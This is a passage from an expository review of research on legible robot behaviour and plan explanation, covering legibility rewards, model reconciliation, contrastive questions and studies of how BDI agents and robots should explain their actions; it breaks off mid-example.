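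Persiani and Hellström make the planner include the observed actions by adding artificial facts to the problem as markers. The first observed action makes the first marker true. Each later action makes the next marker true only if the previous one is already true, and the goal requires the last marker to be true. Any plan that solves the altered problem must therefore include the actions in the order they were observed.

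The second step allows for an observer who knows different facts from the planner. In one example, a scout robot searches a dangerous building while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show. It uses the commander's map to judge how legible a route is and its own map to judge how hard it is to travel, and it crosses some of the obstacles to make its destination clearer.

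Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard kinds of problem, again with simulated observers. Each problem had four candidate goals. The table shows results for six kinds when the observer saw every action and the planner generated 200 plans. A value of 2 means the chosen plan had twice the legibility score, or twice the length, of the most efficient plan.

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
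|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus activities | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Deliveries | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Moving on a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The legibility figures are ratios of the method's own score, so a value of 2 doesn't mean that an observer would be twice as likely to guess the goal. Still, how much longer a plan must be to become more legible depends on the problem. In the campus problem, a plan 10 per cent longer raised the score by about a third, while in the grid problem a plan 35 per cent longer barely raised it.

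When stacking blocks or making deliveries, the agent could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions, much as the formula for legible motion rewards ever wider detours. The small penalty on plan length prevented most of these loops in the delivery task but not in block stacking. A penalty ten times larger kept the plans short but removed nearly all the gains in legibility.

The planner also needs information about how much the observer sees. When the simulated observers missed 80 per cent of the actions and details, the gain in deliveries fell from 208 to 15 per cent, while intrusion detection went from no gain to a gain of 16 per cent.

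### Rewarding one action at a time

A fixed plan is less useful when actions can fail. Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes, in which an action leads to each possible next state with a known probability and earns a reward. The agent then needs a policy instead of a plan. The value of an action, written Q, is the total reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Later rewards usually count less than immediate ones.

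An earlier method by Miura and Zilberstein makes such policies legible by tracking the observer's belief over the whole sequence of actions, which takes a lot of computation. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, avoid this with policy-legible decision processes, which reward each action separately:

legibility reward for action a in state x = exp(β × Q of a for the true goal) / the sum of exp(β × Q of a) over all the goals

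The result lies between 0 and 1, and Faria and colleagues interpret it as the probability an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing this action in this state. A higher β makes this probability more sensitive to differences in value. The agent then uses standard methods to learn the policy that collects the most of this reward.

In a made-up example with β = 1, the furniture robot's goal is to make a chair, and it has to choose its first part. Starting with the seat is a little awkward.

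| First action | Value if the goal is a chair | Value if the goal is a table | Legibility reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the legs | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Pick up the seat | 9.5 | 8 | 0.82 |

The legibility reward for the seat is exp(9.5) / (exp(9.5) + exp(8)), or 0.82. An ordinary agent would pick up the legs, because they have a value of 10 and the seat has a value of 9.5. The seat has the higher legibility reward, so a legible agent has a reason to pick it up and give up half a point of value.

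The formula compares values across goals, so it makes sense only if their rewards are on the same scale. If tables were worth five points more in every state, even picking up the seat would count as evidence for a table. The formula also leaves out everything the observer has already seen.

This simplification makes the method much faster. Faria and colleagues compared the simplified method with the earlier one in simulated mazes, with a two-hour limit per problem. The earlier method failed to finish 40 to 60 per cent of the problems in most mazes, while the new one always finished. When both finished, their routes were about equally legible.

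They also tested the method on 150 people, in this section's only experiment with human observers. Each person watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas, and stopped each video when they thought they knew which one. People who saw the legible policy were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the most efficient policy. Their average time was 15.7 seconds, compared with 18.2, but a wrong answer counted as the full length of the video, so part of this difference comes from the difference in accuracy. Faria and colleagues don't report how much longer the legible routes were than the most efficient ones.

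A reward for legibility can also give an agent too little incentive to finish its task. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* reports this problem in a maze. Once the simulated observer strongly believed that the agent was pursuing its true goal, little reward was left to guide the search for a policy that would complete the task. The paper addresses this by adding another reward to the one for legibility.

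### Changing a policy after training

It may be easier to adjust an agent that already does its job well than to train a legible one. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, leave the training alone and change the values the agent uses to choose its actions:

adjusted value = Q + α × log(probability the observer assigns to the true policy after seeing the action)

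The logarithm is zero if the observer would be certain of the true policy, and it becomes more negative as the probability the observer assigns to that policy falls. Ambiguous actions therefore lose value, and α controls how much. The observer is choosing between policies, so this method also works for agents whose task has no end point.

This observer considers how often each policy would choose the action. With the values in the table, and choice probabilities proportional to exp(Q), a robot making a chair would start with the legs 62 per cent of the time and a robot making a table 88 per cent. Picking up the legs is now evidence for a table, because a robot making a table is more likely to start with them. The probability of a chair falls to 0.41 after the legs and rises to 0.76 after the seat. If α is 1, the adjusted value is 9.12 for the legs and 9.23 for the seat, so the robot takes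 the seat. If α is 0.5, it still takes the legs. People seem to make similar comparisons, as they did in Baker and colleagues' mazes.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on an agent that moves through a tunnel and earns rewards for crossing cells of its own colour. If it hits an obstacle, it loses points and has to start again. A simulated observer tries to infer which of four colours the agent is seeking, so a random guess would be right with probability 0.25.

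| α | Observer's average probability for the true colour | Share of the available reward collected | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 80% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 75% | 87% |

Raising α from 0 to 1 produced most of the improvement in legibility and lowered the agent's reward and its share of completed tunnels by only four percentage points each. Raising α further to 5 hardly made the agent more legible, but increased the share of tunnels it failed to complete from 5 to 13 per cent.

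The observer judged each step separately, so an observer that remembered earlier steps would probably be more confident than in these results. But the observer also evaluated actions with the same neural network as the agent. A person's expectations would not match the agent's values as closely, so a person might be less confident.

### When the observer is a teammate

Legible behaviour can save a team time even if it slows down one member. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two agents that have to meet at one of several exits. Only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell which exit the leader is heading for, so it makes a detour and the two need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a short cut and they need 16.

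Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested whether such savings are common. They first trained two software agents to do a task well together, a leader that knew the order of the targets and a follower that didn't. They then kept the follower's policy fixed and trained the leader on the legibility reward from their earlier work.

In one task, two agents had to collect six food items, and both were needed to collect each one. The team with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than the team with an ordinary leader on five of the seven grid sizes, and took about the same number on the other two. With the legible leader, the follower inferred the next item half a step to one step earlier on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares, and roughly 8 to 17 steps earlier on larger grids.

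In the other task, the agents hunted seven prey that ran away from them. On a 10 by 10 grid, the legible team caught them all in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the ordinary team. On a 15 by 15 grid, the legible team's follower still inferred the next target sooner, but both teams took about 135 steps. On a 20 by 20 grid, the teams did not clearly differ on either measure. Faria and colleagues suggest that the prey had time to cluster while the legible leader was signalling. They propose that a leader could switch to efficient behaviour when the prey start to cluster.

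Their legibility reward depends on values that the agents have already learned, which is a problem if all the agents are still learning. Liu and colleagues instead reward an agent when its teammate's belief moves towards the true goal. They measure the remaining distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome, then average these logarithms, weighting each by its outcome's probability in the first distribution. Here the first distribution is the truth, which gives the true goal a probability of 1 and the others 0. Only one term remains:

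KL divergence = −log(probability the teammate assigns to the true goal)

The paper's formula has the two distributions in the opposite order, but that order would make the divergence infinite unless the teammate was already certain.

With four exits, the follower might first assign the true one a probability of 0.25, which gives a divergence of 1.386. If the leader's next move raises the probability to 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.693. The leader earns the difference, 0.693, multiplied by a weight. If a later move lowers the probability to 0.25 again, the leader loses the same amount.

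Liu and colleagues argue that an agent can't increase its total reward by going round in circles, provided the teammate's belief depends only on the agent's position. This is exactly true only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If they count for less, the agent can increase its total slightly by gaining reward first and losing it later.

In a simulated maze with four exits, agents that used this method with a weight of 0.01 scored 0.89, while the best of five other learning methods scored 0.54. But the other methods don't seem to have included a step for inferring goals, so the legible behaviour may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test with SARSA, another learning method, by removing the legibility reward and keeping everything else the same. The reward raised the team's success rate only from 15 to 20 per cent.

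As the weight increased, the follower went from guessing the exit correctly less than 70 per cent of the time to almost always. It also guessed correctly after only about a quarter of the journey, instead of nearly half. But at a weight of 0.1 the team's score fell sharply, probably because the leader put too much effort into showing the follower where it was going and too little into getting there.

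## When should an agent explain its model instead of changing its plan?

An agent needs to explain its model when the plan people expect is impossible or too inefficient. The mobile robot Fetch, for example, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this and asks it to carry a block across a room will expect it to pick up the block, drive over and put the block down, so tucking in its arm before driving will look pointless. Fetch can't skip this step, and no legible movement would show why it is necessary. Saying "I have to tuck in my arm before I drive" would be enough.

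Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues use this example in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) to introduce model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the observer's model until the plan makes sense in it. They compare much of the earlier work to a soliloquy because it justified a plan in terms of the planner's own model. Such a justification may help an engineer who knows that model well, but it does little for a person who believes something different.

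They write both models in the planning language PDDL, so each model is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal and the actions. The differences between the two models also form a list, and an explanation is a selection from it. To test whether a selection is good enough, they compare two costs in the observer's model:

gap = cost of the robot's plan − cost of the cheapest plan

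If the gap is above zero, the observer can think of a better plan than the robot's. If the robot's plan looks impossible to the observer, its cost counts as infinite. An explanation corrects the observer's model and must narrow the gap. It is complete if it closes the gap, making the robot's best plan also a best plan in the corrected model. The robot may leave things out, but every correction must agree with its own model.

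### Three routes through a building

In a made-up example, a robot carries supplies through a damaged building. Its supervisor believes that route A costs 5, route B costs 8 and route C costs 10, and so expects the robot to take A. The robot takes B, because it knows three facts that the supervisor doesn't:

1. Rubble blocks route A.
2. A side door on route C opens on to a shortcut that would cut the cost of C to 6.
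3. The side door is locked.

| Facts the supervisor has learned | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | A |
| 1 | Impossible | 8 | 10 | B |
| 1 and 2 | Impossible | 8 | 6 | C |
| 1 and 3 | Impossible | 8 | 10 | B |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Impossible | 8 | 10 | B |

Fact 1 is enough to make B the best route in the supervisor's model, so it is a minimally complete explanation, meaning the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's choice look best to the supervisor. But if the supervisor later learns about the shortcut (fact 2), C will look better than B. A supervisor who has also heard fact 3 will still think B is best after learning fact 2. An explanation is monotonic if no later disclosure from the robot's model can undo it, and facts 1 and 3 together are the smallest such explanation.

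The same thing can happen with Fetch. Suppose a person has heard that Fetch must tuck in its arm before driving, and later learns that it must lower its torso as well. If they don't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, they will think the plan is missing a step.

A robot could avoid choosing between facts by listing every difference between the models. In this example that would add only fact 2, but in other cases the list may be very long. The robot could instead mention only the differences that concern actions in its plan. Here that would leave it with nothing to say, because it and the supervisor agree about B, even though it has to talk about A to explain why it takes B.

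For a single trip, fact 1 is probably the better explanation, because fact 3 would puzzle a supervisor who has never thought about the side door. If the robot and supervisor work together for months, a monotonic explanation is worth the extra sentence, because the robot will have other plans to explain and may mention the shortcut when it does.

### Searching through models

Chakraborti and colleagues find a minimally complete explanation by searching through possible versions of the observer's model. Their search starts with the observer's current beliefs and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. It stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is best. In the example with three routes, it would stop after correcting fact 1.

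To build a monotonic explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and finds the most it can safely leave out. Leaving out fact 2 is safe. Leaving out fact 3 makes C look best, and leaving out fact 1 makes A look best, so the program can skip every larger omission that includes fact 1 or fact 3. Fact 2 is therefore the most it can leave out, and the explanation consists of everything else.

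Each additional difference doubles the number of models. Ten differences give 1,024, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, skipping the harmful omissions reduced the number of models the program had to examine to between 32 and 128. The search for minimally complete explanations was still slow, taking 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten.

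The explanations were often much shorter than the full list of differences. In block stacking, the program needed to explain two or three of the ten differences for a complete explanation and three to five for a monotonic one. For a simulated rover, one or two of ten were enough for either. But in the delivery problems, nearly all of the five differences mattered. Chakraborti and colleagues produced the differences by deleting parts of the action descriptions at random. People's misunderstandings are unlikely to be random, so these figures are a poor guide to how long explanations would be in practice.

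A quicker version of the search checks only that the plan works, that every action in it serves some purpose, and that either the plan's cost has fallen or the observer's expected plan has failed. Because it doesn't check whether the plan is best, it can stop too early. In two delivery problems, it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

### How people explain a plan

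*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, reports two studies of whether people explain plans this way. Both were set in a building after a disaster. In the first, 22 people played the robot. For each of 12 planned routes, they had an up-to-date map and a teammate's outdated map, which showed some of the rubble in the wrong places. They had to mark changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the route would work and was the best one.

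The 12 people who had no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. It was easy to be thorough, since the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was in a hurry. Another ten people were told to use as little information as they could, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues, in their book on explainable planning, take this as a sign that people naturally produce explanations of this type. But the instructions came close to stating the definition of a minimally complete explanation. The result shows that people can find such explanations when asked, while the first group's answers suggest that many would otherwise say more.

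Participants agreed more strongly that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the route's cost with that of particular alternatives. Others left out facts that the teammate could work out from the robot's success, such as that a corridor is clear if the robot has already driven down it.

In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor in a game. They saw the robot's route on their own map and had to decide whether it was the best route or just one that worked. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. The people who asked usually answered correctly. On some maps, the explanation showed only that the route would work, and people generally noticed that it didn't prove the route was best.

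The results cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they don't show how many would have been right without one. The study also didn't test monotonic explanations, which would require people to learn new facts over time. And the robot had an advantage it would rarely have elsewhere, because the researchers had drawn the participants' maps and knew exactly what was on them.

### Why this rather than that?

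Someone who questions a plan often has a particular alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three planned tasks and collected 168 questions about them, of which 157 were "why" questions. In the largest group, 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan at all. In another 35, they asked why the plan used one action rather than another at a certain point. Krarup and colleagues call such questions contrastive because the person is asking, openly or by implication, "why this rather than that?"

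To answer a question about a plan, the system turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include this action", adds it to the planning problem and runs the planner again. The user can then compare the new plan with the old one and ask further questions. In one example, a warehouse robot called Tom sets up a shelf about 8 minutes into a 20-minute plan. If a user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least 8 minutes later, the system produces a plan with that delay, which takes 27.5 minutes.

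The system doesn't need to know what the person believes, as long as the person and the planner use the same names for actions and objects. But it shows the consequences of an alternative without correcting the belief behind the question. If the supervisor asked "Why not A?", the planner would find no plan that used A, so the supervisor would learn that A was impossible, but not that rubble was in the way.

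A question can also improve the plan, because planners don't always find the best one. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions, and with one of the resulting constraints, the planner found a plan about a third shorter than the original. Answering a question usually added less than four seconds to the planning time, though in 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit.

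They then asked 20 people to use the system until they were satisfied that they understood a plan. Everyone saw the original and alternative plans side by side, but the system highlighted the differences and costs for only half of the participants. The median rating for satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The significance test appears to treat each rating as coming from a different person, which would overstate how certain this difference is. Since both groups saw the alternative plans, the study also can't show whether contrastive explanation itself helps. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind the planner's choices, which a comparison of two plans doesn't provide.

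Model reconciliation can use contrastive questions too. In a version described by Sreedharan and colleagues, the person names the alternatives they have in mind, and the robot reveals only enough of its model to make its plan look at least as good as those. If the supervisor asked only about C, the robot wouldn't need to reveal anything, because the supervisor already believes C is worse than B. These explanations can be shorter, but the person may need to ask several questions.

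### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

The 2017 method requires a complete copy of the observer's model, but a robot might know most of what its supervisor believes and be unsure about four points, such as whether the supervisor has heard about a collapsed passage. The supervisor could then have any of 16 (2⁴) models. Sreedharan and colleagues show how to find one explanation that works for all of them.

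The program can check two models instead of all 16. In the most permissive model, every uncertain point makes the task easier, and in the strictest, every uncertain point makes it harder. If the robot's plan is the best one in the permissive model and still works in the strict one, it is best in all 16. Any rival plan that works in one of the 16 also works in the permissive model, where it is no better than the robot's plan.

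An explanation that covers every possibility will often include things the person already knows. The robot can avoid this by first asking, for example, whether the supervisor knows that a passage has collapsed. If the supervisor says yes, the robot may not have to explain anything.

Even someone who knows all the facts may not see that a plan is best. In the 2018 game, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was the best one on their own map. This may be partly because they had little to lose by asking, but people also can't compare every possible route in their heads. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem or showing the person a worse alternative.

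A language model can infer what someone has misunderstood from the way they phrase a question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use one with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the arm can't pick up the "greenish cup", the language model works through the robot's records:

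- whether the robot knows of any such object
- whether the action is in fact possible now
- whether the robot has located the cup in the room
- whether the robot has the skill but some condition for using it isn't met

The robot uses the first mismatch it finds as its explanation, so it can ignore everything else the user believes.

The 2017 method also assumes that the robot's model is right. A real robot may have missed the cup or recorded an open microwave as closed. In Besch and colleagues' system, the user can reply "But the microwave is open!", and the robot updates its record. If the robot can't see an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The user's corrections are useful when the user can see something that the robot can't, but a mistaken user can put an error into the robot's model.

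Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, with three runs of each. It was right every time about objects the robot hadn't located and 78.8 per cent of the time about unmet conditions. Many of its mistakes came from obscure names in the robot's records, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4 per cent. The system's advice on how to recover was right 78.1 per cent of the time. The same language model did considerably worse when given only the camera image and general background, so the system's accuracy depended partly on the robot's records.

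One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers, and no users with motor impairments took part in the tests. The language model was fairly small, so a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose that the robot and the person correct each other throughout a task. The aim is to reduce the sum of two mismatches:

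total mismatch = difference between what the person expects the robot to do and what it plans to do + difference between what the robot expects the person to do and what they plan to do

In an example from Moorman and colleagues, a person and a robot prepare a dinner party. The person can interrupt at any time, and the robot asks for clarification when the person does something it didn't expect. The robot then uses a language model to work out which of them is missing a fact, and either updates its own model or tells the person. Moorman and colleagues have proposed an experiment but not reported results. Both sides would start with correct but incomplete facts, so the experiment would not show what happens when the person and the robot contradict each other and the language model has to determine who is right.

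### When the question isn't whether the plan is best

Model reconciliation was designed to show that a plan is the best one, but people often have other questions. The wheelchair user who asks about the greenish cup, for example, wants to know why the arm can't pick it up, and that question involves no plans to compare.

A person may also want to know why a robot has no plan at all. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies this question for systems that combine separate choices with continuous change, such as a car that changes gear while its speed varies. No program can determine in every such case whether a plan exists. When a planner fails, the task may be impossible or the planner may have missed a solution. Sarwar therefore checks, within set limits, whether any plan could reach the goal.

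To explain why a task is impossible, Sarwar's method follows candidate paths to the goal and looks for a minimal set of conditions that can't all hold together. For a delivery robot, these might be the journey length, the battery capacity and the charge required on arrival. The explanation corrects the person's beliefs about those conditions. Another method in the same thesis looks for waypoints that every path must pass through and uses them to divide an impossible task into smaller ones, which can help show where the task fails.

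Someone who meets a robot in a corridor may simply want to know what it is doing. If the robot recites its plan from the beginning, the first few steps may be of little use. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose the steps that best distinguish the robot's plan from the others the listener considers possible:

information gained = log(probability of these steps under the robot's plan) − log(their average probability under all the plans the listener considers possible)

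Suppose the listener considers three plans equally likely. A step that appears in all three provides no information. If a step appears only in the robot's plan, its probability under that plan is three times the average, so the gain is log 3, or about 1.1.

Ten people tried to identify the goal of a simulated warehouse robot from its description of its plan. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. In plan order, the description began with "I will navigate to the central corridor". The informative order began with the objects the robot would collect and the door it would use. With the informative order, people chose the correct goal from a list of three 85 per cent of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, about two steps. To do as well, they needed to hear about half of the plan when the robot listed the steps backwards, and almost all of it when the robot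 listed them in order.

The method assumes that the listener already knows the building and what the robot can do. The supervisor would learn from it that the robot was taking route B, but not that there was rubble on route A.

### A longer explanation or a costlier plan

When the expected plan is possible but inefficient, the robot has a choice. It can follow the plan that people expect and say nothing, or follow its own best plan and explain. It can also choose a plan in between, which needs only part of the explanation. In the 2018 study, Chakraborti and colleagues gave participants routes of all three types:

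| Route | Average cost to the robot | Average number of map changes in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| In between | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the person's map | 16 | 0 |

A simple way to choose is to give each map change a cost, w, and add it to the cost of the route:

total cost = cost of the route + w × number of map changes

With the averages in the table, the robot's best route has the lowest total when w is below 2, the intermediate route when w is between 2 and 7.5, and the route the person expects when w is above 7.5. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the averages come from different maps. But they show why a longer route might be worth taking to shorten the explanation when the robot has a poor radio link or its supervisor is busy directing a rescue.

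The formula makes the route in between look better than it may be in practice. That route needed a shorter explanation, but participants asked for one about as often as they did for the robot's best route, because both looked inefficient on their maps. They asked much less often when the robot took the route they expected. Some participants asked for an explanation of nearly every odd route and others seldom did, so a robot would have to learn w for each person.

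An explanation is also more worthwhile when the robot will make the journey often. On these averages, taking the expected route instead of the best one adds 10.5 to the plan's cost on every trip, whereas the supervisor may need to hear about the rubble only once. By the second or third trip, the savings may outweigh even a long explanation. A robot that meets a different visitor in the corridor each time has to repeat the explanation, and may do better to take the route they expect.

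## Should a stated explanation name a goal, a belief or a step of the plan?

A stated explanation should usually name both the goal an action serves and the belief that led the agent to choose it. If the listener already knows one, the other is more useful. Naming a later step of the plan helps mainly when the action would otherwise look out of place.

Researchers have studied this choice mostly with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store their beliefs, goals and chosen plans as separate items. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human planning. A programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with a trigger (such as a new request), a condition and a list of steps. When a plan's trigger occurs and the agent's beliefs satisfy its condition, the agent can adopt the plan as an intention. A step may be an action or a smaller goal with plans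 of its own.

The program looks up these items to decide what to do, so it can also cite them when someone asks why it did something. Unlike model reconciliation, this doesn't require a model of what the listener believes.

### One question, several answers

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of an agent that wants coffee. Its goals and actions form a tree, with "get coffee" at the top and three options below it:

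| Option | Condition | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad coffee, free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee | Good coffee, free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good coffee, expensive |

Suppose Ann is out and the agent goes to the shop. If someone asks why, the tree supplies several true answers:

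- a goal: "I wanted coffee from the shop."
- beliefs: "I had money, and Ann was not in her office."
- a preference: "I prefer shop coffee to kitchen coffee."
- a later step: "I had to be at the shop to buy coffee there."

If the agent had first gone to Ann's office and found that she had left for a meeting, it could add that it had tried to get coffee there and failed.

The belief about money explains how the agent could buy coffee from the shop, and the belief about Ann's absence explains why it ruled out another option. An explanation that cites only what made the action possible would omit Ann's absence, although that may be why the agent spent any money. The program also leaves out the goal at the top of the tree, because "I wanted coffee from the shop" already implies "I wanted coffee".

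### How people explain what they do

Explaining actions by goals, beliefs and preferences comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of how people explain behaviour, and *Why Bad Coffee?* adds later steps to these. Malle argues that we explain deliberate actions mainly by giving three kinds of reason: desires, beliefs and "valuings", which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) illustrates the first two with a boy who opens a window. He did it because he wanted to see who was outside, or because he believed someone was outside, and a listener who hears either reason can guess most of the other.

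People can also explain a deliberate action by saying where the person's beliefs and goals came from, or what enabled the person to do it. But they most often give reasons, and there is evidence that they explain robots' behaviour in the same terms.

In a 2019 review of social science research on explanation, Tim Miller adds that people want explanations to be contrastive, like the answers that Krarup and colleagues' system gave to questions about plans. They also want them to be selective, and expect to hear only one or two of the many causes involved. Selection is the hard part for a BDI agent, because dozens of beliefs and goals in a large tree may contribute to a single action.

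### Goals or beliefs?

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, discuss three studies of how to select explanations. They were designing virtual colleagues for training simulations, who would have to explain their actions to trainees. In the first study, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played a scenario about a fire on a ship, then explained 12 of the characters' actions as they would to a trainee. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained a single belief or goal and 26 contained two. In total, the explanations contained slightly more goals (62) than beliefs (52).

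The instructors then chose the most useful explanation for each action from two goals and two beliefs in the agent's tree. In the second study, 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting chose an explanation for each of 16 actions by a virtual fire officer. Their options were two goals, one belief and the next thing the officer would do or achieve.

| How the action fits into the plan | Instructors who chose a goal | Instructors who chose a belief | Novices who chose a goal | Novices who chose a belief | Novices who chose the next step |
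|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several actions that are all necessary | 83% | 17% | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| A step in a fixed order | 72% | 28% | 57% | 34% | 10% |
| One of several alternatives | Not tested | Not tested | 16% | 85% | 0% |
| Necessary only under certain conditions | Not tested | Not tested | 4% | 97% | 0% |

Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The novices overwhelmingly chose explanations that named a belief when the officer had picked one of several alternatives or had acted only because some condition held. This makes sense, because several alternatives can serve the same goal, so naming the goal doesn't explain why the officer picked one over another.

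The instructors seem to have favoured goals more than the novices did. But the study with instructors didn't include alternatives or conditional actions, for which the novices most strongly preferred beliefs. For steps in a fixed order, both groups chose goals more often than beliefs.

In the third study, which Broekens, Harbers and colleagues also describe in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, 30 people who already knew how to make pancakes rated the usefulness of explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5. Each person saw explanations that gave only goals, only beliefs or only next steps. When the cook chose between alternatives, goals averaged 3.0 and beliefs 2.4, whereas the novices in firefighting preferred beliefs to goals.

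Harbers and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with a task learn more from beliefs, which are harder to guess than goals. That is plausible, but the studies used different tasks and questions, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

Explanations that named the next step scored only 2.0 for alternatives and 1.8 for steps in a fixed order, but 3.4 for groups of actions that were all necessary, the highest average in the study. Each of these groups formed one stage of the recipe, so people could tell from the next step what the stage was for.

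No type of explanation scored above 3.4, perhaps because each contained only one item. When participants saw the cook's whole tree and marked the items they would mention themselves, they chose 1.7 on average, often a belief and a goal. Harbers and colleagues therefore recommend citing the belief and the goal directly above the action, and adding or changing items for particular kinds of action.

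The listener's age may matter a little too. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017), a small humanoid robot described how it helped a fictional boy, Jimmy, manage his diabetes. When Jimmy's blood sugar was low, the robot told him to take dextrose. It could explain this with a belief (Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar) or a goal (it wanted to teach him to cope).

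Nineteen children with diabetes and nineteen parents each chose between a belief and a goal to explain each of nine such actions. The median child chose the goal six times and the median parent seven times. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only one action in nine. Both groups already knew a lot about diabetes, so their preference for goals fits the idea that beliefs are less useful to people who know the task.

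People's preferences also don't show how an explanation will affect them. Abdulrahman and Richards tested a virtual adviser that gave university students tips for reducing study stress and explained them with beliefs, goals or both. How strongly students intended to follow a tip depended on the type of explanation, but also on the tip itself, their own circumstances and their relationship with the adviser.

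### Saying what the agent prefers

Unlike these studies, the survey in *Why Bad Coffee?* offered people preferences as explanations. The 109 respondents ranked five explanations of why the agent got its coffee where it did. They ranked two above the rest, one that combined a preference with beliefs and one that gave a specific preference, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop".

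Both did better than an explanation that cited the agent's goal and the beliefs that made its action possible, which is close to the combination that Harbers and colleagues recommend. An explanation that stated a vaguer preference, "This is the best possible coffee available", came last except among people whose agent had gone to the shop, in which case it was true without qualification.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, repeated the comparison with 74 people and a phone assistant called SAM. SAM's user normally walks or cycles home, but today SAM has bought a bus ticket without asking. The explanation people liked best combined beliefs with a preference. It said that there was no bicycle, that money was available and that the bus was the fastest way home.

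Winikoff and Sidorenko used the rankings to estimate how each element of an explanation changed the odds that someone would prefer it. Including a preference multiplied the odds by about 11, a belief by 2.3 and a goal by 1.7. Including a later step (that SAM had to buy the ticket before the user could take the bus) reduced the odds by 69 per cent.

These figures come from five explanations of a single purchase, so they may not apply to other cases. The only explanation that included a later step was also the longest, which could account for its lower ranking. The goal SAM cited, letting the user catch the bus, was also obvious from the ticket, so stating it gave the user almost no new information. The preference explained why SAM had chosen the bus, which was probably what the user wanted to know.

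An agent can cite a preference only if its program represents one. In the coffee example, the programmer has to record the quality, price and distance of each option and specify which of these factors matters most. Similarly, the robot in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) compares two whole plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and uses the differences to explain which is better.

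### When a robot should explain itself

The explanations discussed so far were all given on request. A household robot that explained every movement unasked would soon be tiresome, so it also needs to decide when to explain itself. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a user who asks a robot to clear dirty cups off a table and put them in the dishwasher. The user expects the robot to go to the table first because it is nearer, but the robot drives to the dishwasher and opens it.

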